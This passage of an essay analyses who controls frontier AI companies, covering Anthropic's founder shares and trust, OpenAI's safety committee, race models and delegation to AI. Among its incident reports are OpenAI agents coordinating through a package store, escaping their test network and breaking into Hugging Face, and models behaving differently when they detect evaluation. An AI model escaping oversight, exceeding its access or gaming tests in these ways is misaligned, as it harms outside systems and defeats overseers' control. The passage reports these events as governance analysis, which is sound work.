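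This control barely depends on how much of the company the founders own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Amodei owned only about 2% before the sale, one of the smallest stakes for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would not affect the Class F votes.

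If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three to three over a board candidate. If 70% of Class A votes favour the candidate, 70% of the Class F votes also count for the candidate, who wins. A deadlock therefore gives public shareholders a decision they would otherwise never make, so founders who want to keep outside investors from deciding have a good reason to compromise.

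Class F lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to a Reuters story reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, and founders' successors count towards the minimum. Until Class F lapses, departures can reduce the number of people needed to direct the votes, from four when there are seven members to two when there are three.

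The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the other four directors through its Class T share, which has no expiry date. Trustees have no financial interest in the company, and four of the five seats were filled by late October 2026. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and their backgrounds support his view.

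The trust shifts some of Anthropic's dependence on its founders to the trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have produced trustees who care about Anthropic's mission or who are reluctant to oppose the founders.

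### Replacing Amodei or stopping a training run

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who form a majority of a full board, or replace them with others who agreed. Amodei and his sister have two of the seven votes. The founders couldn't use Class F shares to protect him, because those shares carry no vote on the trust's four seats.

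The trust's majority is thin, and at times it has not existed. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the board had three trust appointees and three other directors, the two Amodeis and one elected by investors. The chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. To dismiss him, the trust's three appointees would therefore have needed a fourth vote from a director the trust had not chosen. Even after losing his job, he might have kept his place in the Founder LLC, since the grounds for removal that Reuters listed do not include dismissal without cause.

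A training run is easier to stop, at least for Amodei, who can order a halt himself. A majority of directors could presumably instruct him to stop one, and replace him if he refused. The trustees would again have to act through the directors, because the filing excludes them from daily management and from setting strategy. If that took two weeks, they could still interrupt a run that lasts for months, but not a release planned for the next morning. Public shareholders could not intervene at all.

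It is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. When Stokel-Walker asked about a powerful but potentially dangerous model, Frazier had not seen any explicit rule that the board must decide. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But a committee that supervises risk may not have the power to veto a product. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

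The trust's position is not secure either. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. This seems to be a change, or at least a clarification, because the certificate of incorporation that loops examined gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required its consent. But loops guessed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under its separate agreement, which was not public.

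If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees can win a dispute with the founders only if enough employees stay neutral or side with the trust. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety decision and most of the staff supported him. The founders and staff might then strip the trust of its power. Trustees who expected this would probably not attempt the dismissal, even though the share gives them the right to. They would have a much better chance of succeeding if the founders were already in conflict with one another or with their employees.

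After Class F lapses, the trust will keep its majority and face no comparable bloc of votes. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that outside shareholders can't replace all of their directors at once. KSL notes that companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers. In the long run, the arrangement should make Anthropic less dependent on its founders, but it does little to reduce their influence over the next few years.

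### OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Stokel-Walker traces this power to a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

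For an ordinary release, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene after that, so Altman can block a release on his own but can't guarantee one.

The committee's independence depends on which boards its members sit on. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. These appointments make a refusal more likely than if every member also helped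 run the business.

Zuckerberg, by contrast, could replace any Meta directors who tried to dismiss him, because he has more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Musk also holds shares with extra votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Reuters said the company's recent stock market listing had concentrated power with him.

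Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together long held just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. If they agreed, they could remove the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so he has less protection than Zuckerberg even though he runs a larger AI business.

| Company | Who has the decisive votes | Who can change most of the board | Could others dismiss the chief executive? |
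|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of the seven founders, except on the trust's four seats | The trust | Yes, if the trust's four directors agree |
| OpenAI | The foundation, on the choice of directors | The foundation | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Not in practice |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk | Probably not |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Page and Brin, if they agree | Yes |

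### A proposal to name who can refuse

Most of these arrangements determine who chooses the people in charge. They give much less guidance on who must stop a dangerous project, or on what evidence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from that gap. It defines control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping it still makes a difference, and being held accountable if they fail to do so. A right to warn or to publish a report does not count as control.

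They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company can stop a project, and who is accountable if it goes ahead and causes harm?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to examine them?

An acceptable answer must name a person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested one may say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. By that standard, Anthropic's filing half answers the first question. It describes in great detail who chooses the directors, but if Frazier read it correctly, it doesn't clearly name the person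 who must refuse a release.

On the second question, they found no frontier company that had described who outside it can stop anything. Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees does not meet their test. They compare the plan with bank supervision, which Anthropic itself cited as a model. A bank supervisor is not paid directly by the bank, can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can use that order to freeze a product. Anthropic's evaluators would get access and could publish what they found, but would have none of these three advantages.

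OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to an exception. It has explicit power to halt releases, and its chair has no seat on the commercial board. But it belongs to the foundation that controls the company, so it is only partly an outsider. The European Commission is a real outsider, but it can take a model off the market only in Europe.

The paper proposes three remedies. Each company would record every consequential decision, who made it, and any objection raised beforehand. A supervisor inside the company, paid from a common fund and not answerable to the chief executive, could halt three kinds of action: training runs above a stated size, releases of models above a stated capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to check it, and its rule for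 which checks must finish before the next step begins.

A company could publish its decision records and the two durations next week without anyone's agreement. Giving the supervisor the power to halt would require a contract that takes effect once enough companies have signed, and making that power last would require a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract would be weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their evidence is mainly analogies with other fields, and they concede that none of the theories they draw on establishes that the measures would work.

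Under the proposal, a supervisor with the power to stop a training run would also be one more person whose nerve and judgement could decide the outcome. Swiss regulators worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use their strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023, and a bolder regulator might have used them.

### How few people decide, and what they decide

Across the five companies in the table, perhaps thirty or forty people have a vote or an office that lets them settle a major question about frontier AI, alone or with a few colleagues. They include Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Pichai, Page and Brin, Anthropic's founders and trustees, and the directors of Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Several have more than one source of influence. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, a director and a member of the Founder LLC, and his sister chairs the board and sits on the committee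 that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

Even in a small group, each member can have little influence. One of seven founders changes the result of a two-way vote only when the other six split evenly. That would happen about 31% of the time if each of the six voted by tossing a coin, and about 1.5% of the time if each had a 90% chance of taking the same side. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, so the lower figure is probably closer, and replacing one of them would rarely change a vote. Replacing Zuckerberg, by contrast, would put a different person in charge of every shareholder vote at Meta. But the calculation leaves out the founders' influence on each other, and Amodei's real power in the LLC may lie in persuading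 the other six.

Sceptics can reply that formal voting power overstates what anyone can do. A chief executive needs researchers to train a model, suppliers to provide the chips and investors to pay for both. Directors rely on the chief executive for much of what they know. People with formal power may also find that using it fails, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. In a law paper described by Fortune (2026), Fried and co-authors warn that independent directors who guard a company's mission can even bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission.

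Voting control also does not protect an executive from anyone other than shareholders. Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety, and they could not force a change because of Zuckerberg's votes. But in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

Formal authority is a better guide to who can stop a project than to who can build one, because training a frontier model takes the cooperation of thousands of people, while one person in the right position can cancel the run. Decisions to delay a run, withhold a model or decline a product therefore fit the argument that a handful of people decide. Examples include Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations and its choice not to develop image and video generators. Share votes matter most after such decisions, since they help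 determine whether an executive who gives up revenue keeps the job.

Votes and titles explain much less about the quality of safety work. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Neither Altman nor the foundation's committee could have used their authority on a danger that no one had recognised. A release also follows potentially hundreds of decisions about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and staff well below the chief executive make most of them. A new chief executive would change those decisions mainly by hiring different people and rewarding different work, which could take longer than training the next model.

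## How novelty and speed change the room for individual choice

Executives with the same legal freedom and the same votes behind them may still make the same choice, because circumstances make one option obvious. In the 1970s the psychologist Walter Mischel distinguished strong from weak situations to explain when this happens. In a *strong situation*, rules and cues show people clearly what to do, and most of them do it whatever their personalities. In a *weak situation*, the cues are missing or ambiguous, so people rely on their own beliefs and habits. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with traffic lights. Almost everyone stops at a red light, but when the light turns yellow, some drivers brake and others speed up.

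Workplace researchers break a situation's strength into four parts: how clear the cues are, how consistent they are, how much constraints limit what a person may do, and how serious the consequences of a decision are. One analysis cited by Alaybek and colleagues found that conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in tightly specified work, such as operating nuclear equipment, than among poets and lyricists. In a study of 17 manufacturing organisations, conscientious and careless employees differed less in how safely they behaved when their organisation had a strong safety climate.

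In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the origins of the claim that strong situations narrow the range of behaviour, and found that it had less evidence behind it than textbooks implied. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) then tested the claim in *Revisiting situational strength*. They pooled 301 sets of results from cooperation experiments with 25,670 participants and found that strong situations did narrow the range of behaviour. Cooperation games are very different from decisions about a frontier model, so this supports the general idea without showing how large the effect would be at an AI company.

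Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a weak situation in most respects. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may misbehave, few laws constrain the decision, and test results are ambiguous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a new model passes such tests, a trusting executive can be reassured, while a suspicious one can reasonably discount the result.

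Serious consequences normally leave less room for individual choice, but here they can favor opposite decisions. A company loses money immediately if it releases a system late, but may face no consequences for months if it releases a dangerous one. Without a settled safety standard, the launch date may be the clearest guide, and it can lead very different executives to the same decision. So novelty doesn't always give individuals more influence.

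### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several people at the company had to interpret signs for which they had no precedent. OpenAI's technical report traces the first to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages. The attempt failed but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the unauthorised access.

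On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. Investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The investigators took the store offline and introduced new restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July.

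The next day agents began using the store to get out again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them with the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in a day later. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported findings by METR, an independent research institute, that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

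It is hard to say whether someone else would have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the test was meant to produce hacking, and the people on call had little reason to expect agents to organise themselves through a package store, so the signals were ambiguous to them. Whether an engineer stopped the run might have depended on how cautious or busy they were. A written rule to end the test if agents communicated in unplanned ways would have led even a busy engineer to stop it.

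Executives made an earlier decision about monitoring. Two employees emailed them months before the attack to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed.

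This is better evidence of individual discretion than the decision on 27 June, because the executives had a specific warning and could have acted on it. Their answer also shows how much the deadline influenced them. A Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that OpenAI's president, Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. A different security chief might therefore have changed more than a different chief executive. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously.

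Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, which suggests an industry-wide blind spot. According to 杨, OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, so choices inside the company probably explain part of the difference, although a company that looks harder for such incidents will also find more.

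A study by Alaybek and colleagues suggests how a chief executive's views might reach the person on call. They surveyed 363 employees twice, two weeks apart, about how clearly and tightly various people at work defined what the employees should do. Top management's influence passed through co-workers and immediate supervisors. If the same is true of security staff, a chief executive who wants them to stop tests more readily has to change what their managers and colleagues expect.

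Novelty also wears off. After the attack, OpenAI promised more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The next person on call who sees agents leaving each other notes will have a precedent and probably instructions to follow.

### How many decisions fit into one correction

Novelty gives people room to make different choices, and speed affects how long those choices stand before anyone outside the company can change them. Dividing the time outsiders need to correct a choice by the time between decisions gives a rough measure of this.

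The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models; legislators added those during negotiations. The powers to enforce those rules took effect on 2 August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. In that time OpenAI released GPT-3.5 (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering (September 2024), and GPT-5 (August 2025). Every Claude and Gemini model on the market in August 2026 was also released during that period.

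The intervals have shortened. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 by July 2026, eleven months after it released GPT-5. That is about one new version every eight weeks if it skipped no numbers. By the end of September it was holding back GPT-6.1, according to 杨. Some of these updates are small and involve no major safety decision, so eight weeks is the short end of the range.

| Outside response | Time needed | Eight-week intervals in that time |
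|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, counted from the proposal | 63 months | about 34 |
| EU enforcement powers, counted from the political agreement of December 2023 | 32 months | about 17 |
| METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, counted from OpenAI's disclosure | 5 weeks | less than 1 |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, counted from the same disclosure | 5 weeks | less than 1 |

Outsiders can move quickly when they only need information. Alabama's attorney general could demand documents within weeks because the office already had that power, but a subpoena doesn't stop a release. New binding rules took years, though the EU figures make the general problem look worse than it is, because the Act covers far more than frontier models and 27 countries had to agree on it. Officials who already hold a broad power can use it almost immediately, as Hegseth did against Anthropic in February.

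The amount of change in each interval also matters. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, which would be eightfold growth in a year. Such figures usually measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, so they do not mean that a model becomes eight times as useful or dangerous.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Pistillo and colleagues cite an outside estimate from METR that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI systems inside the company probably contributing. If that doubling holds more widely, a regulator who takes one year to act now falls as far behind as one who took two years at the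 earlier pace.

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Governments had begun to respond, but he worried that their early actions were "at least a year out of step".

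Amodei's explanation involves novelty as well as speed. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but it was unclear exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. But a legislature that waits until it understands a technology may then have very little time to act.

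Amodei runs a company that benefited from the light rules of those years, which is a reason to be wary of his defense of them. He also concedes that governments often have good reason to move slowly, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Still, the dates support his basic point that AI companies move faster than lawmakers. An executive who makes a poor release decision today may make several more before a new law could correct the first.

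### When the room is on fire

Up to a point, speed gives the person in charge more room for choice, but an extreme emergency can have the opposite effect. Dyson uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire", for situations in which everyone runs for the door and personality hardly matters. Personality also matters little in routine business, because officials follow the procedure. Leaders' choices differ most in the wide range of situations between these two, where several options are reasonable.

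OpenAI's response on 20 July looks like a case of the burning room, because almost any executive would have responded as it did. Once the company concluded that its agents were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face, it told Hugging Face and began containment the same day.

The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* argues that external crises can leave foreign policy more open to leaders' choices, which seems to conflict with Jervis's point. Its example suggests how both can be right. If Al Gore had become president after the 2000 election, the United States would probably still have gone to war in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 left any president with few options at first. They then created a longer period in which a president could win support for policies that had not been feasible before, and who was president mattered a great deal in that period.

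AI incidents may follow the same course. Containment was the obvious step in July, but it took judgement to decide how much research to slow down and whether to delay the Astra model, as Sabin reports OpenAI did in August. Amodei also made a judgement when he treated the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for his own company to slow down, since he could easily have dismissed it as another company's failure.

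A psychological model gives the pattern a numerical form. Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, argue that aggressive and peaceable people differ most under moderate provocation and less when provocation is very weak or very strong. They point out that this resembles the Rasch model, which test designers use to relate a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. Adapted to the question of stopping a training run, the equation could be:

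p(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^−(caution + danger))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, "danger" is how alarming the evidence looks, and "caution" is how cautious the executive is by disposition. In this invented example, one executive has a caution score of +1 and another has a score of −1.

- **Little sign of danger (−4):** the cautious executive stops the run 5% of the time and the bold one 1%, a gap of about 4 percentage points.
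- **Mixed evidence (0):** the figures are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points.
- **Unmistakable danger (+4):** the figures are 99% and 95%, and the gap is back to about 4 points.

Schmitt and colleagues were writing about personality and provocation, so their model is only an analogy here, and it has no term for time. Still, it shows why an emergency that removes all doubt should also remove most of the differences in how executives act.

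Haste can reduce individual choice even when no one is alarmed. Someone with ten minutes to decide will usually follow the existing plan, which in a company preparing a launch is to go ahead with it. Two executives may therefore agree when neither has time to read the test results, even if they would have disagreed after studying them for a week.

### Handing decisions to AI systems

If development accelerates much further, people may stop making some decisions. Pistillo and colleagues use *handoff* for the process in which a company delegates its AI research and development to AI agents. They divide this process into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Handoff would be complete when AI agents could develop their successors without any human direction, review or authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues say frontier companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

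Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the result. These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how they relate to the speed of research.

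People now review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of agent activity, about 100,000 a week, and staff manually review about 50 of those. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough.

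Decision-making has changed least. According to the paper's summary, companies are increasingly handing important decisions about safety and deployment to AI agents. According to its more cautious main text, people still set the broad direction, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and similar figures still control the most consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. The paper's evidence fits the main text better. In one Anthropic project, for example, agents designed every experiment but a person chose the direction.

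Companies have a clear incentive to delegate more work to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are waiting for human input around 80% of the time, so eliminating all of that waiting could cut a session to about a fifth of its length. Each step a company automates also makes the remaining human steps a larger share of the delay.

Handing decisions off to AI systems could reduce individuals' influence even if they still formally approve those decisions. Suppose an AI system proposes a training run, summarises the evidence and recommends approval, and the responsible executive has an hour to read it. Another executive given the same summary and the same hour would probably approve it too. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing for this by planting flawed proposals and recording how often people override them. Catching most of the flaws would show that an executive is still exercising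 judgement rather than approving whatever the system recommends.

But someone must first decide what to delegate. An executive who reserves decisions about large training runs and shutdowns for people shapes every later decision of those kinds, and giving them to AI agents may be hard to reverse. A few people could therefore matter a great deal during the transition and much less afterward.

### A forecast that turns on one committee

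*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, imagines such a moment. A fictional company called OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. In September 2027, OpenBrain's staff find worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is only months behind. In October, after a memo about the problem leaks, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose whether to carry on or slow down.

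The scenario has an ending for each choice. If the committee carries on, AI systems eventually wipe out nearly all of humanity. If it slows down, the company switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives, with a few people holding enormous power. The scenario illustrates a weak situation with very high stakes, in which ambiguous evidence would lead reasonable committee members to vote differently. It isn't evidence that real AI development depends on a few people, because its authors chose to make the story branch at the committee's decision.

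The authors have since revised their dates more than once. Even at publication, 2027 was closer to the year they thought most likely than to the middle of their range. In late 2025 they moved their forecasts later, with Kokotajlo's central estimate at around 2030. In spring 2026 they moved them earlier again because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. The revisions affect when such a committee might meet, but they don't settle whether a few people would really make the decision alone.

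### The speed that leaves most to the individual

Individuals probably have the most room for choice at an intermediate speed, when decisions come faster than outsiders can correct them but slowly enough for the people in charge to understand the evidence and disagree about it. For frontier AI, that suggests decisions spaced weeks to a few months apart. If years passed between model generations, legislators, courts and outside researchers could set a standard before the next release, and executives would increasingly face clear rules about what they could do. If people had only minutes or hours to decide, most would follow the existing plan, react to the immediate danger or accept an AI system's recommendation.

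The limits are rough, and they would move if governments gained standing powers to intervene or if better tools helped people understand test results faster. A major release every two months or so falls inside the range. Stopping a group of misbehaving agents may already fall below it. In an incident Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At that speed, much of the outcome depends on choices made weeks earlier about what the agents could reach and who could shut them down without asking permission.

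## Competition and whether a rival would do the same thing anyway

An executive can have legal freedom, secure votes and enough time to think, and still change very little, because a rival may do whatever the company declines to do. For example, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. People who make this *replaceability argument* can accept that executives differ, because they claim only that rivals undo most of the difference, so that almost none of the effect of any one choice remains.

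The argument can also justify joining a race. In a comment on StanislavKrym's repost of Amodei's announcement, RogerDearnaley imagined a careful company with roughly an 80% chance of developing very powerful AI safely, and competitors with about a 60% chance. If the careful company has a 50% chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%. If it quits, that chance falls to 60%, so quitting looks worse than staying in.

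But that calculation assumes the careful company doesn't affect how its competitors behave. If its presence makes everyone hurry, and the others would have a 75% chance without that pressure, quitting would be the better choice. Much of the disagreement about replaceability is about how rivals respond.

### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies those responses with a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

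A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case has two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In one example, µ and e both equal 1, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8.

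If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to the team, since its AI would work 80% of the time, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because it faces an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. That incentive disappears when both teams' safety has fallen to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would prefer a safer race.

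For n teams, the formula is:

s = µ / (e × n)

This applies if the result is below 1; otherwise the teams choose complete safety. Five teams with the same µ and e would each choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little hope of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 buys a safety level of only 0.3. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

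| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

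Every team in the model has the same enmity and follows the same reasoning, so no leader is unusual. But its assumptions make it easy to illustrate the replaceability argument by calculating what would happen if one leader insisted on complete safety. In the first race in the table, nobody knows any team's capability. If one team chose complete safety and the other kept its safety level at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the careful team would usually lose.

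But a rival that knew about the careful team's decision would not stay at 0.5. Against a slower opponent it has less need to cut corners, and its best response is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then drops to about 12%, and the careful team still wins one race in three. The total effect is about six times the direct one, so the surviving share is about 6. This requires the rival to believe that the careful team won't change its mind. The careful team would be tempted to, because once the rival had become more careful, it could improve its own prospects by cutting corners again.

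This very simple model has one race, one winner and no customers, courts or second chances, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. Real companies learn from each other's accidents and can lose business when a product goes wrong. Still, the model shows that fierce competition doesn't by itself make one team's caution pointless. The effect of that caution depends on whether the rival sees a slower competitor as a chance to relax or to pull further ahead.

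### Whether the technology would arrive anyway

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody will build the AI. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that this is inevitable. It compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" rather than to a captain steering a ship. It argues that physical limits and economic incentives ensure that people develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, and that banning a technology only delays it.

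The main evidence that a rival would do the same thing anyway is that inventors often have the same idea independently. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because many competent chemists could have made the discovery once generators could supply enough electricity.

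These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, at least for inventions of this kind. They are weaker evidence about technology in general, because double discoveries attract attention. If an inventor had an idea that nobody else would have had for another 30 years, there was no second inventor, so we can't tell how long the wait would have been.

The word "roughly" also matters. Over several centuries, a ten-year delay hardly counts as a different path. But Amodei believes even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well. So someone could accept nearly all of Mechanize's view of the long run and still think the date matters enormously.

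In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and the conclusion that people should stop trying to steer technology. Drago defends differential development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. A government might pay for better vaccines and air filters before AI makes it easier to design a virus. Even if the defences and the AI capability are both inevitable, fewer people would die if the defences came first.

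*Water Above the Ocean* largely shares the determinist view and agrees that the way a society produces things predicts much about it. It objects to a second claim in the Mechanize essay, that a highly automated world will be very good by default. The essay gives that claim a paragraph and a half and no real evidence. The claim matters because people who can't stop a technology have little to lose by going along with it if the result will be good anyway, but a great deal to lose if it won't.

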